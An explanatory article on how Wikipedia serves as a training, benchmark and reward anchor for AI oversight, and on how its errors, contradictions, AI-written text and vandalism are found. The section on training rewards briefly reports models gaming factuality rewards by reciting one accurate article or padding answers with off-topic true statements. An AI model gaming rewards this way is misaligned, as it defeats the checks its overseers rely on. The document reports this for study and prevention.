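# Keeping human-curated reference works trustworthy for AI oversight: what Wikipedia shows

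## What reference works do in AI training, evaluation and oversight

Reference works, such as encyclopedias, dictionaries and medical handbooks, are texts that people use to look up facts. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also train models on them, set tests from them and compare models' answers with them. They use Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia that volunteers write, for all three.

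The broader term *reference corpus* covers any body of text that people have selected, written and checked so that others can look facts up in it. Such corpora matter for *AI oversight*, in which people, or tools they trust, check and correct what an AI system says and does. People overseeing a system that produces thousands of pages a day can't verify each statement from memory, so they need a source outside the system to compare it with. The comparison is only as reliable as the corpus, and it loses its purpose if the corpus contains text copied from the models.

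### Language models and three uses of a reference corpus

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build a model by running it over a very large amount of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions come close to what people wrote. Further training then makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The basic procedure does not look up facts, although many products now add a search step. The model generates a date of birth from the same learned patterns as the rest of the sentence, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers commonly call such errors hallucinations.

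Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that AI researchers train models on Wikipedia, have systems retrieve passages from it as ground truth for checking claims, and take the correct answers for tests from it.

Wikipedia is used almost universally as training text, and Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built the tests in *HalluLens* on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. But training on more of it does not automatically make a model more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two kinds of extra training for small models that write biographies. One used the opening sections of people's Wikipedia pages, and the other used the model's own biographies, with claims removed if a classifier rated them false based on the model's internal activity.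 For one model, Mistral 7B, Wikipedia supported 30% of claims before any extra training, 55% after training on Wikipedia text and 77% after training on the filtered biographies. Every trained version also wrote far less, with around ten claims per biography compared with the original's 63. Training on Wikipedia text probably did less well because it covers many people about whom the model had learned little, which encouraged the model to make statements it had no basis for. The experiment still depended on Wikipedia for both the labels that trained the classifier and the final scores.

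The second use is as the answer key for a benchmark, a standard set of tasks developers use to compare models. Bang and colleagues generate questions from Wikipedia pages and draw new ones for each test, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. Errors in Wikipedia carry over into any answer key that researchers make from it.

An answer key covers only a fixed set of questions. Checking free text requires looking up whatever claims the model makes. Developers often give this job to a *judge model*, a second language model that receives a claim and passages from the corpus and decides whether the passages support the claim.

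### Scoring a biography claim by claim

The best-known procedure for checking a model's text against a reference work is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked models for biographies, split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information, and had people check every statement against the English Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. They split up the sentences because whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

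Suppose a model writes a short biography of Ida Korsund, an invented chemist, and it splits into ten claims:

| Claim in the biography | Korsund's Wikipedia article | Label | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | Same | Supported | True |
| She was Norwegian | Same | Supported | True |
| She was born in Bergen | Same | Supported | True |
| She was born in 1902 | Has 1904 | Not supported | False |
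| She studied in Oslo | Same | Supported | True |
| She worked on fish oils | Same | Supported | True |
| Her textbook appeared in 1938 | Same, by mistake | Supported | False |
| She won a national science prize | No mention | Not supported | False |
| She taught evening classes | No mention | Not supported | True |
| She died in 1981 | Same | Supported | True |

Wikipedia supports seven of the ten claims, so the biography scores 0.7. Seven of the ten are also true, but not the same seven. The model got credit for repeating Wikipedia's mistake about the textbook and lost credit for a true statement about evening classes. These two errors happen to cancel out here, but they may not in a real test.

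A model's overall score is the average over all the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the corpus supports a claim, every claim counts equally, and the corpus does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because that combination comes reasonably close to meeting all three. Contested history or new science would meet them much less well.

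Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so *FActScore* introduced an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a judge model to check each claim against them. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each model tested, but they were less reliable on single claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the method.

The score does not count omissions, so a model that writes three safe sentences can beat one that writes a full page. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measured both support and coverage for 20 models in September and October 2026, using Wikipedia articles and web pages as the corpus. The corpus supported 93% of what GPT-5 Nano wrote, but the model's output covered only 9% of the facts in the corpus. Gemini 3 Flash covered 35%, the most of any model, with 64% of its statements supported.

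### Turning the score into a training reward

Developers can also use a score that a computer can calculate to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a numerical reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward includes the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, Wikipedia's content directly affects what the model learns to write.

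Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, built a system of this kind. It works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each training question the researchers fetched the relevant articles from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated November 1, 2023. A judge model split the reasoning into single facts and checked each against those articles. The reward has three parts:

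- +1 if the output follows the required format, −1 if not;
- +2 for a correct final answer, +1 for an explicit refusal to answer, −1 for a wrong answer;
- the share of facts in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports, from 0 to 1.

A correct answer with three of four facts supported scores 1 + 2 + 0.75 = 3.75. A well-formatted refusal scores at least 2, so it always scores higher than a wrong answer, which gets at most 1 even if all the facts leading to it are supported.

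The results follow this arithmetic closely. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, one 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, while its refusals rose from 20% to 41%. Its correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, so the model became more cautious but not more knowledgeable. A version with twice the parameters improved slightly, from 3.7% correct to 5.3%. Caution is useful for oversight because a refusal misleads nobody, but little of it came from the Wikipedia reward. When Ren and colleagues rewarded only format and Wikipedia support, wrong answers rose from 74% to 81%. Adding the Wikipedia term to the other two reduced them from 61% to 58%, a difference of nine questions. On a Chinese version of the test, the same addition raised wrong answers from 41% to 58%. The clearest evidence for the Wikipedia term came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level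 science, where rewarding format and Wikipedia support together gave 47% correct answers, compared with 39% for format alone.

An independent test by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, was even less encouraging. They rebuilt five methods for training models to be more factual, including KnowRL. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and on a common benchmark none gave a substantial gain over the same model without the extra training. With KnowRL's reward, the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 35% to 28%. One cause is that the reward looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and open-ended requests do not come with one. Amatya and colleagues used a single small model, trained each method once and had smaller training budgets than the original papers, so larger efforts may do better.

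Models can also game rewards of this type. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that answers every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article. Every claim is supported, but none of them helps the person who asked. The paper's remedy was to reward detail and relevance as well. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt that reward, relevance carried so little weight that adding true but off-topic statements still raised an answer's reward.

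*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) drops partial credit. It checks an answer against web pages and gives it a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise. It reports 39% fewer hallucinations in long answers, with little loss of other skills. Unlike KnowRL's rule, this one doesn't lower the reward for statements the pages don't address, whether those statements are true or invented. Someone who designs a reward has to choose between penalizing true statements that the corpus omits and letting invented ones through, and the choice matters less as the corpus becomes more complete.

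### Wikipedia as a gold standard

Researchers call an answer or a document "gold" when they treat it as correct for a test. Several papers that use Wikipedia as gold also report where it fails.

The main problem, as with the evening classes in the Korsund example, is that a true claim counts as an error if the reference page lacks it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* counts a claim as correct only if the person's Wikipedia page supports it. Its limitations section acknowledges that a model may have learned true things elsewhere, and that the automatic checker makes mistakes. On claims that people had already labelled, the checker agreed with them 83% of the time.

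Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven got the label because Wikipedia did not mention something it would probably have mentioned if true, such as an actress's part in a well-known film. Three were annotators' errors, typically because the information was on another page. In one case Wikipedia was at fault, because a table listed only one award for a film's director while the text mentioned several and cited a news article that did not support this.

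In a study by Amatya and colleagues, the choice of reference corpus changed the scores of model-written biographies more than any of the training methods did. They scored the same biographies against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the scores dropped by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of the other claims may rest on poor websites, so the web score isn't necessarily better. Two of the researchers also checked 300 of the web-based verdicts by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A "supported" verdict is therefore fairly dependable, but "not supported" often means only that the checker found no evidence.

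For each subject, Giordano and Razniewski's corpus contains the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A language model extracted reference facts from these texts. To test their judge, the researchers gave it these facts as if a model under test had written them. The judge confirmed 91% of the facts from Wikipedia and 56% of the facts from the web.

The judge confirmed 91% of the Wikipedia facts and 56% of the web facts, but these figures don't measure how accurate either source is. Each fact came from the same collection that the judge then searched, so a Wikipedia fact was in effect compared with the article it came from, and a false statement in the article would have passed. Giordano and Razniewski attribute the low web figure mostly to searches that missed the right passage and to web facts that were garbled or off the subject. The test does show that the checking method works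 well on the compact, orderly statements that an encyclopedia yields. When the researchers altered facts by swapping in details from other subjects, the judge accepted only 2% of them. But because about one Wikipedia fact in eleven went unconfirmed, a model that reproduced those facts perfectly would still score only about 91%.

### What an anchor is

An *anchor* is a reference corpus used as the fixed standard against which an AI model is trained, scored or checked. "Fixed" means that everyone in a comparison uses the same copy, as Ren and colleagues did with their dated copy of Wikipedia. The same corpus can be an anchor in one project and not in another. If a developer mixes Wikipedia into a training collection with other text, it influences the model but isn't a standard for it. It becomes an anchor when the developer singles it out as the text a model should match.

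An anchor is different from the truth. Min and colleagues deliberately measure whether a chosen source supports a statement, and leave open whether the statement is true in any wider sense. Bang and colleagues call an output a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. They treat factual accuracy as a separate matter that needs an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. A model with old training data may therefore name the wrong host of the latest Olympics without hallucinating in this sense. An anchor is an outside authority that people have chosen to rely on. It is suitable for that role if it is right often enough and people can find and correct its errors.

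An anchor should add the work of somebody who compared a claim with evidence. A claim's popularity is no substitute for that work, because a thousand websites may have copied the claim from one careless post. In Giordano and Razniewski's corpus, 21% of the web documents were from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, so part of the agreement between Wikipedia and "the web" came from comparing Wikipedia with itself or with Wikidata.

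Whether a source can serve as an anchor doesn't depend on its size. The web collections that developers use for training are far larger than any encyclopedia, but nobody has checked them as a whole, and they contain contradictions, spam and old errors alongside good material. A database of a few thousand carefully reviewed drug interactions could be an anchor for a medical model, but its coverage would be narrow. Broad coverage is why so many researchers turn to Wikipedia.

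### Wikipedia in outline

Wikipedia began in January 2001. Anyone can change most of its pages without credentials or permission, and the change appears at once. The volunteers who do this are called editors. Their rules require that readers be able to find each claim in a reliable published source, and forbid editors to publish their own discoveries on Wikipedia.

The software keeps every version of every page. A reader can open a page's edit history, see when each change happened and which account made it, and compare any two versions. An editor who objects to a change can *revert* it by restoring an earlier version. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about its content in public. Editors have trusted some volunteers, called *administrators*, with the power to delete pages, protect them from editing and block accounts.

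The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, runs the servers, develops the software and raises the money. It leaves nearly all decisions about articles to the volunteers. There are more than 300 *language editions*, such as the English and the Korean Wikipedias, each with its own articles, editors and rules. Most AI research uses the English edition, which is the largest. Findings about it may not hold for a small edition with a handful of active editors.

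This openness makes Wikipedia a good test case for what an anchor needs. Outsiders can measure how long a false statement stayed up, read the argument over whether to remove it and see who took part. Few other reference works expose their mistakes this way. Wikipedia's records also cover 25 years, including failures, and AI developers already depend on it, so its faults affect them now.

Other reference works are produced differently from Wikipedia. A scientific journal publishes new findings under the authors' names after an editor and outside reviewers have read them, whereas Wikipedia publishes before checking, reports only what others have published, and lets contributors use pseudonyms. To review a drug for a medical database such as the Cochrane Library, a team fixes its question and method in advance, searches for all the relevant trials and rates their quality. A Wikipedia article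 on the same drug rests on whichever sources its editors happened to find, ideally including that review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invites specialists to write signed entries and expects them to keep those entries up to date, while no particular person is responsible for a Wikipedia article.

Wikipedia's experience therefore applies only partly to these works. Any of them can contain text written by a language model or cite a source that does not contain the claim attributed to it. Anonymous vandalism is mainly a problem for works with open editing. For journals, fabricated data and lasting errors are bigger risks, because reviewers seldom see the full data and errors can stay in print for years when only the publisher can correct them.

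## Verifiability: can a claim be traced to its source?

Readers usually have to judge a Wikipedia article by its sources because its authors are pseudonymous. Even an editor who is certain of a fact needs a source for it. Anyone who doubts a claim, including someone using Wikipedia to check an AI system, can then consult the source.

### The core content policies

Verifiability is one of three policies that determine what a Wikipedia article may contain. It requires reliable published sources and puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores material. Editors must provide an inline citation, which is a footnote attached to the passage, for quotations, anything editors have challenged or are likely to challenge, and contentious statements about people who are alive or recently died. The source must state the information explicitly. Other editors may remove anything that lacks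 a required citation.

The policy of *no original research* bars editors from adding their own discoveries or new conclusions they reach by combining sources. If one report gives a factory's emissions and another gives the local asthma rate, an editor may not write that the factory causes asthma unless a published source draws that conclusion. The *neutral point of view* policy requires articles to represent all significant views in reliable sources, fairly and in rough proportion to their prominence.

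Editors don't always follow these rules. Many claims have no citation, according to Sáez Trumper (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*. Editors mark such claims with a "citation needed" tag, and Sáez Trumper's software helps them find more of them in ten language editions. The software does not test whether existing citations support the text.

### How editors rate sources

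Editors look for sources that are independent of the subject and have a reputation for checking facts. Academic work usually ranks highest, and self-published material is mostly unacceptable. When editors disagree about a source, they debate it on a public noticeboard.

Editors of the English Wikipedia discuss some sources so often that they have kept a public list of the outcomes since 2018, called the perennial sources list. They class sources as generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors generally prohibit their use) or blacklisted (usually because people kept adding links to them as spam). The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, became the first deprecated source in 2017. A rating can depend on the topic or the date. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable up to October 2020, but generally unreliable from November 2022, when it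 began publishing AI-written articles with many errors. Other language editions make their own judgments.

The list settles only a small part of the question. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, found that 12.7% of the English Wikipedia's citations go to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. The remaining 84% go to sources with a different rating or none. About one article in five cites at least one generally unreliable source. Even a good rating doesn't show whether a particular page contains a particular claim, because ratings apply to whole publications.

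### True, cited, verifiable and verified

The article on Ida Korsund, the invented chemist, includes the sentence "Her textbook appeared in 1938." In this example, the book's title page gives 1936, but a newspaper obituary mistakenly gives 1938.

- The sentence is *true* if the book did appear in 1938, which it did not.
- It is *cited* if it has a footnote, wherever the footnote leads.
- It is *verifiable* if a reliable published source contains it. The obituary makes it verifiable even if the article doesn't cite the obituary.
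- It is *verified* once somebody has opened a source and found the statement there.

If the footnote leads to the obituary and an editor has read it, the sentence is cited, verifiable and verified, but still false. If the footnote leads to a history of Norwegian chemistry that discusses Korsund but no textbook, the sentence has *failed verification*, meaning that its cited source does not contain the claim. The two footnotes look equally good on the page. A sentence can also be verifiable without a footnote. Wikipedia's no original research policy gives the example that Paris is the capital of France, which nobody is likely to dispute.

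The long-time Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer found real cases of each kind in an experiment he describes in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025). Each day for a month in late 2025, he asked ChatGPT to find an error in the featured article on Wikipedia's main page. Featured articles have passed the site's strictest review, and only 0.1% of articles are featured. Bayer checked every alleged error by hand and confirmed at least one in 28 of the 31 articles.

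The article on the actor Chris Pratt said that *People* magazine had ranked him second among the sexiest men alive in 2014. The cited news story supported this, but Bayer concluded that the magazine probably never published a numbered ranking. The claim was therefore verified but probably false. The article on a New York skyscraper said it had 24 elevators, but the database it cited listed 18, so the claim failed verification. Another article cited a correct source but summarized it hastily, saying that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946. The source said only that there were no roads for vehicles, and mentioned older ones for pack animals.

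### The Wiki Education audit

Wiki Education is an American non-profit that helps university classes and other newcomers write for Wikipedia. It brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In the first half of 2025, its staff noticed more and more text with typical signs of a chatbot, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They ran all 3,078 new articles from their programs since 2022 through Pangram, an *AI detector*, which estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 articles, about 6%, none from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

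About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles. Its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, says that only 7% of the articles contained invented sources, which the staff had expected to find. But more than two-thirds failed verification because plausible sentences cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

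An invented source is fairly easy to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. Failed verification is found only when somebody reads the source, and most of the text that Wiki Education later removed had looked acceptable at first. Cleaning up the articles took staff far longer than the students had probably spent on them. Staff moved some articles back to draft pages, cut others to a few lines and proposed several for deletion. Other editors cancelled some of the deletion proposals.

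Experiments on language models suggest why the footnotes go wrong. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The same review describes a test of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. Even when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

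From autumn 2025, Wiki Education used the AI-text detector Pangram to check students' edits almost as soon as they made them. Its new training told students never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, and anyone whose text Pangram flagged got an automatic email. Pangram flagged text in live articles from 5% of the 6,357 new editors that term. Wiki Education had expected about 25%, based on the earlier trend. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many students would have avoided pasting chatbot text without the training and emails.

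In 2026 Wiki Education also required authors to trace flagged claims to their sources. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. The text may return if the author can do this. Staff use flags only to select text for checking, not as proof that a chatbot wrote it. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (Wiki Education, 2026) reports that the flagged share of student text peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Most flags are on drafts and exercises. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much chatbot text Pangram misses, so part of the fall may be due to students getting better at disguising it.

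In a new exercise, students take a passage that Pangram flagged in an earlier student's work, read the cited source and look for the claim. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, has found a verification failure every time he has done this kind of check on flagged work. He knew which texts Pangram had flagged, so his checks were not blind.

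Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* records that students added 49,500 references in autumn 2025 alone. Reading each source for five minutes would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A detector that picks out the riskiest tenth makes the task manageable but leaves the rest unread.

### The missing comparison with human writing

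Wiki Education did not check the sources of the 2,900 articles that Pangram left unflagged, so the audit can't show how much of the failure rate is due to chatbots. Students who write every word themselves also misread sources and misplace footnotes, and those who paste in chatbot text may have been more careless to begin with.

Researchers from Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education later ran student edits from 2015 to late 2022 through Pangram without giving it the dates, and it correctly classified all of them as human-written. This is good evidence that Pangram rarely misclassifies students' prose as AI-generated. But the researchers tested only who wrote the text, not whether the sources supported it, so their check does not fill this gap.

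*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest thing to a baseline. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to split the sentences of 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies into single claims. The model then compared each cited claim in the main text with its source, if the source was freely available online, and found no support for 26.5% of the claims it checked. It also found that the rest of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in the opening sections.

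The 1,485 people include everyone in the *FActScore* test, which uses their Wikipedia articles as its answer key. So *FActScore* can mark a model's statement as supported even when the source Wikipedia cites doesn't contain it. The statement may still be true. Editors often use one footnote for a whole paragraph, and the evidence may be in a book that the software couldn't read. The labels are also imperfect. Three of the researchers labelled 160 claims by hand and agreed only moderately (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's.

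The 26.5% figure isn't directly comparable to Wiki Education's two-thirds, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of articles. If an article has ten cited claims, each with an independent 26.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.735¹⁰, or about 95%. If one bad sentence is enough for an article to fail, as Wiki Education's description suggests, ordinary biographies could fail more often than the flagged student articles.

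The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most flagged articles is much harder to explain as normal carelessness. On the same assumptions, nine or more of the ten claims would fail in only about one article in 20,000. Sentences often contain several claims, which makes such widespread failure more likely. If each sentence had three claims and failed when any one of them did, nine or more of ten sentences would fail in about 5% of articles. Failures also cluster, since a careless editor may write a whole article. Even so, a rate above half is far higher than Walden and colleagues' figure would suggest.

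Claims added by newcomers may be less well supported by their sources than claims on Wikipedia as a whole. A Wikimedia Foundation researcher checked 51 claims that people with fewer than ten edits had added in December 2025. The researcher posted the results in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest were in other languages or would not open. Some of these newcomers may have used chatbots, so the sample may include AI-written text.

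Even without a baseline, the audit has two practical results for anyone who maintains a reference corpus. Software that checks only whether sources exist would have passed 93% of the flagged articles, and a flag from Pangram was a good reason to read an article's sources, whatever the failure rate in other articles. To measure the extra harm from chatbots, reviewers would have to read the sources of flagged and unflagged articles from the same terms without knowing which had been flagged.

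### Facts that contradict each other

Another way to find errors is to compare Wikipedia with itself, which requires no access to outside sources. Semnani and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE that does this in five steps:

1. A language model splits a passage into single facts.
2. CLAIRE takes one fact and searches a copy of the English Wikipedia from November 1, 2024 for related text, including tables. Each search returns 15 passages.
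3. The model reads the passages and chooses what to do next. It can search again, gather details to tell apart people or things with the same name, or get a short explanation of a technical term. It has ten steps in total.
4. It gives the fact a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that something in Wikipedia contradicts it, and presents the evidence.
5. A person reads the evidence and decides.

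Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but a search for contradictions has to continue. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. A checker that started with the Niemeyer article could have accepted the wrong age and stopped.

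To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across English Wikipedia, that range would mean between 38 and 122 million contradicted facts. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. These figures don't measure how many statements are false, because one side of a contradiction may be correct, and two articles that repeat the same mistake don't contradict each other.

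These conflicts carry over into benchmarks. AmbigQA's questions should each have a single clear answer, but 4.0% of its items conflict with something elsewhere in the same copy of Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, which tests whether systems can check claims against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" could have been labelled "refuted" based on another article. A model can therefore lose points for finding the better article, and a difference of one or two points between models may mean little.

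The researchers also published WikiCollide, a collection of 955 facts that people labelled as contradicted or not. About a third are contradicted, a high share because the researchers picked suspicious facts. More than half of the contradictions involve numbers, and nearly a quarter are differences of one unit, such as a year.

CLAIRE scored an AUROC of 75.1% on the test half of WikiCollide. This means it would score a random contradicted fact higher than a random sound one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. It ran on GPT-4o, so newer models may do better. Many of its false alarms came from people with the same name, harmless rounding or statements about different dates. For example, one article can say a five-cent subway fare from 1904 is worth $2 and another $1.70 without either being wrong.

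CLAIRE is more useful as an assistant than as a judge. Eight experienced editors each searched one article for half an hour with CLAIRE and another for half an hour with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on a typical article may be smaller.

### Checking claims against their sources with AI

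Other tools compare a claim directly with the source in its footnote. Meta AI released an early one in 2022, which estimates whether a claim follows from a source and draws on a collection of 134 million web pages. The volunteer editor Alaexis made a more recent one, *AI Source Verification*. When an editor clicks on a footnote, a language model compares the source with the claim, and the tool reports whether the source supports the claim, partly supports it or does not.

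Alaexis tested several models for this job and posted a summary in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*. Claude did best, with a specificity of about 70% and fewer than 15% false positives, and open-source models were slightly worse. The two figures are hard to interpret together, because specificity normally means the share of good items that a test correctly passes. A specificity of 70% would imply that Claude wrongly flags the other 30%. Alaexis may have counted false positives as a share of all checks.

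The difference matters because most claims on Wikipedia probably have adequate sources, and a tool that checks them all has many chances to be wrong. Two measures describe such a tool. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad items that it catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Take an imaginary tool with 90% sensitivity and a 15% false positive rate, and give it 1,000 claims:

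| | Mostly sound articles | Poor articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 100 | 300 |
| Unsupported claims flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 135 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 72% |

The same tool wastes most of an editor's time on sound articles but works well on poor ones, so it makes sense to use it first on text that looks risky, such as newcomers' edits or passages a detector has flagged.

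The software often can't open the source. In the Wikimedia Foundation's test, it fetched a page for 192 of 251 claims with a web link, about three-quarters. Websites blocked most of the other requests. Another 20 edits cited works without a link, such as books. Scientific papers can also be hard to retrieve. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, built a tool that helps peer reviewers check citations, and it could get the full text of only 57.6% of references. It found the relevant evidence 98% of the time when it searched abstracts, but 68% when it searched full papers. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors shouldn't reject a source because it is expensive or hard to reach. If they start to prefer sources that a machine can open, articles may lose some of their best evidence.

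A source may also support only part of a sentence. The Foundation's researcher gives the example of a sentence saying that Soundgarden was one of the first grunge bands to sign with a major label when it signed with A&M Records in 1989. This sentence contains about four claims, and a source may confirm only three. The first fifty sentences in the test averaged 4.5 claims each. Most editors would accept a source that omits something obvious, but a model may not. In a small trial with 37 claims, gpt-oss-20B was good at spotting unsupported claims but too strict with the others. For instance, it flagged a source for not mentioning that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. Alaexis found that existing tools also fail when several footnotes each support a different part of a sentence.

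Larger models also make mistakes. Of the 56 errors that ChatGPT reported in Bayer's experiment, Bayer confirmed 38. One of the false alarms concerned the video game *Terraria*. ChatGPT rejected a source for the game's sales figure because the source was about a different game, but the source mentioned the figure in a passing comparison. In another case, ChatGPT found a real error in an article on a British coin but proposed new wording that its cited source did not support.

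People therefore have to open the source before they act on a flag, get hold of the books and paywalled articles that the software can't reach, and judge whether a source is good enough for the claim. If the claim fails, an editor has to decide whether to reword it, find a better source or remove it. In the Chris Pratt case, the footnote would have passed any check of this kind, and the doubt arose only because someone compared the news story with the magazine.

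## Vandalism: finding and undoing deliberate damage

People add some false claims to Wikipedia on purpose. An edit made to damage a page is *vandalism*. Most pages accept changes at once, so editors can't keep all vandalism out. Most of their defences are meant to find the damage and undo it quickly.

### Vandalism, honest mistakes and plausible falsehoods

Suppose three people edit the article on Ida Korsund, the invented chemist. One replaces the opening paragraph with an insult, which is vandalism. Another copies the wrong year for her textbook from the newspaper obituary, which is an honest mistake. The third adds a well-written sentence saying that she advised the Norwegian fisheries ministry in 1947, with a footnote to a real book that doesn't mention this. If the third editor knew the claim was false, it is a *hoax*, a deliberate falsehood written to look like a genuine entry. Wikipedia's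 guidelines treat hoaxes as a less obvious form of vandalism. The same sentence would be an honest mistake if the editor had pasted it from a chatbot and believed it.

Software and reviewers cannot observe intent, so they have to infer it from the wording, the size of the change and the author's record, which are often not enough to settle the question. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) asked an experienced editor to mark 1,000 Wikidata edits as "keep" or "revert", and the editor was unsure about 245 of them. The sample had more hard cases than an ordinary day's edits because the researchers deliberately drew edits from every level of suspicion.

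Some honest errors come from edits that were sound when they were made. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) describes a check of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted scientific papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, so a patroller who examined those edits would have had no reason to object. Only about a quarter of the 1,181 citations told readers about the retraction.

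### The path of a bad edit

Before saving an edit, Wikipedia's software checks it against *edit filters*, which are rules that volunteers write. A filter might look for common obscenities, or for a new account deleting most of a long article. It can warn the person, mark the edit for others to check or refuse to save it. Filters catch only patterns that somebody has foreseen, and a false date has no pattern that distinguishes it from a correct one.

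If the edit gets through and goes live on the English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG scores it within seconds. If the score is high enough, the program reverts the edit and leaves its author a warning.

Edits that the bot does not revert appear in a public list of recent changes. Volunteers called patrollers work through this list, often with tools that highlight edits with a high risk score. Other editors keep *watchlists* of pages they care about and see each new change to those pages. Watchlists bring in people who know the subject, but they protect only pages that an active editor watches. Readers who find damage can also undo it themselves.

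If one page attracts repeated damage, administrators can protect it. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. If one person causes the damage, editors usually issue up to four warnings of increasing severity, and then an administrator blocks the account to prevent more damage.

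Some language editions also use a feature called Flagged Revisions, which can hide a newcomer's edit from readers until an experienced editor approves it. The German Wikipedia introduced it in 2008. Researchers who studied 17 editions with the feature found that it substantially reduced the vandalism readers saw and had few measurable drawbacks, according to *FlaggedRevs study finds that concerns about limiting Wikipedia's "anyone can edit" principle* (2023) in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. Even so, the feature has lost popularity, and a follow-up by the same team attributes the decline partly to conflicts within the editing communities and between them and the Wikimedia Foundation (The Signpost, 2025).

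### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

Two volunteers, Christopher Breneman and Naomi Amethyst, created ClueBot NG in 2010. It learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or constructive, whereas its predecessor used hand-written rules.

The program first turns an edit into numbers, such as the share of capital letters, the amount of text removed and the author's number of previous edits. It also scores the words. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of edits are vandalism and that "stinks" appears in 30 of every 1,000 vandal edits and 1 of every 1,000 good ones. Among 100,000 edits, the word would appear in 150 vandal edits and 95 good ones, so an edit containing it would have a 61% chance (150 ÷ 245) of being vandalism.

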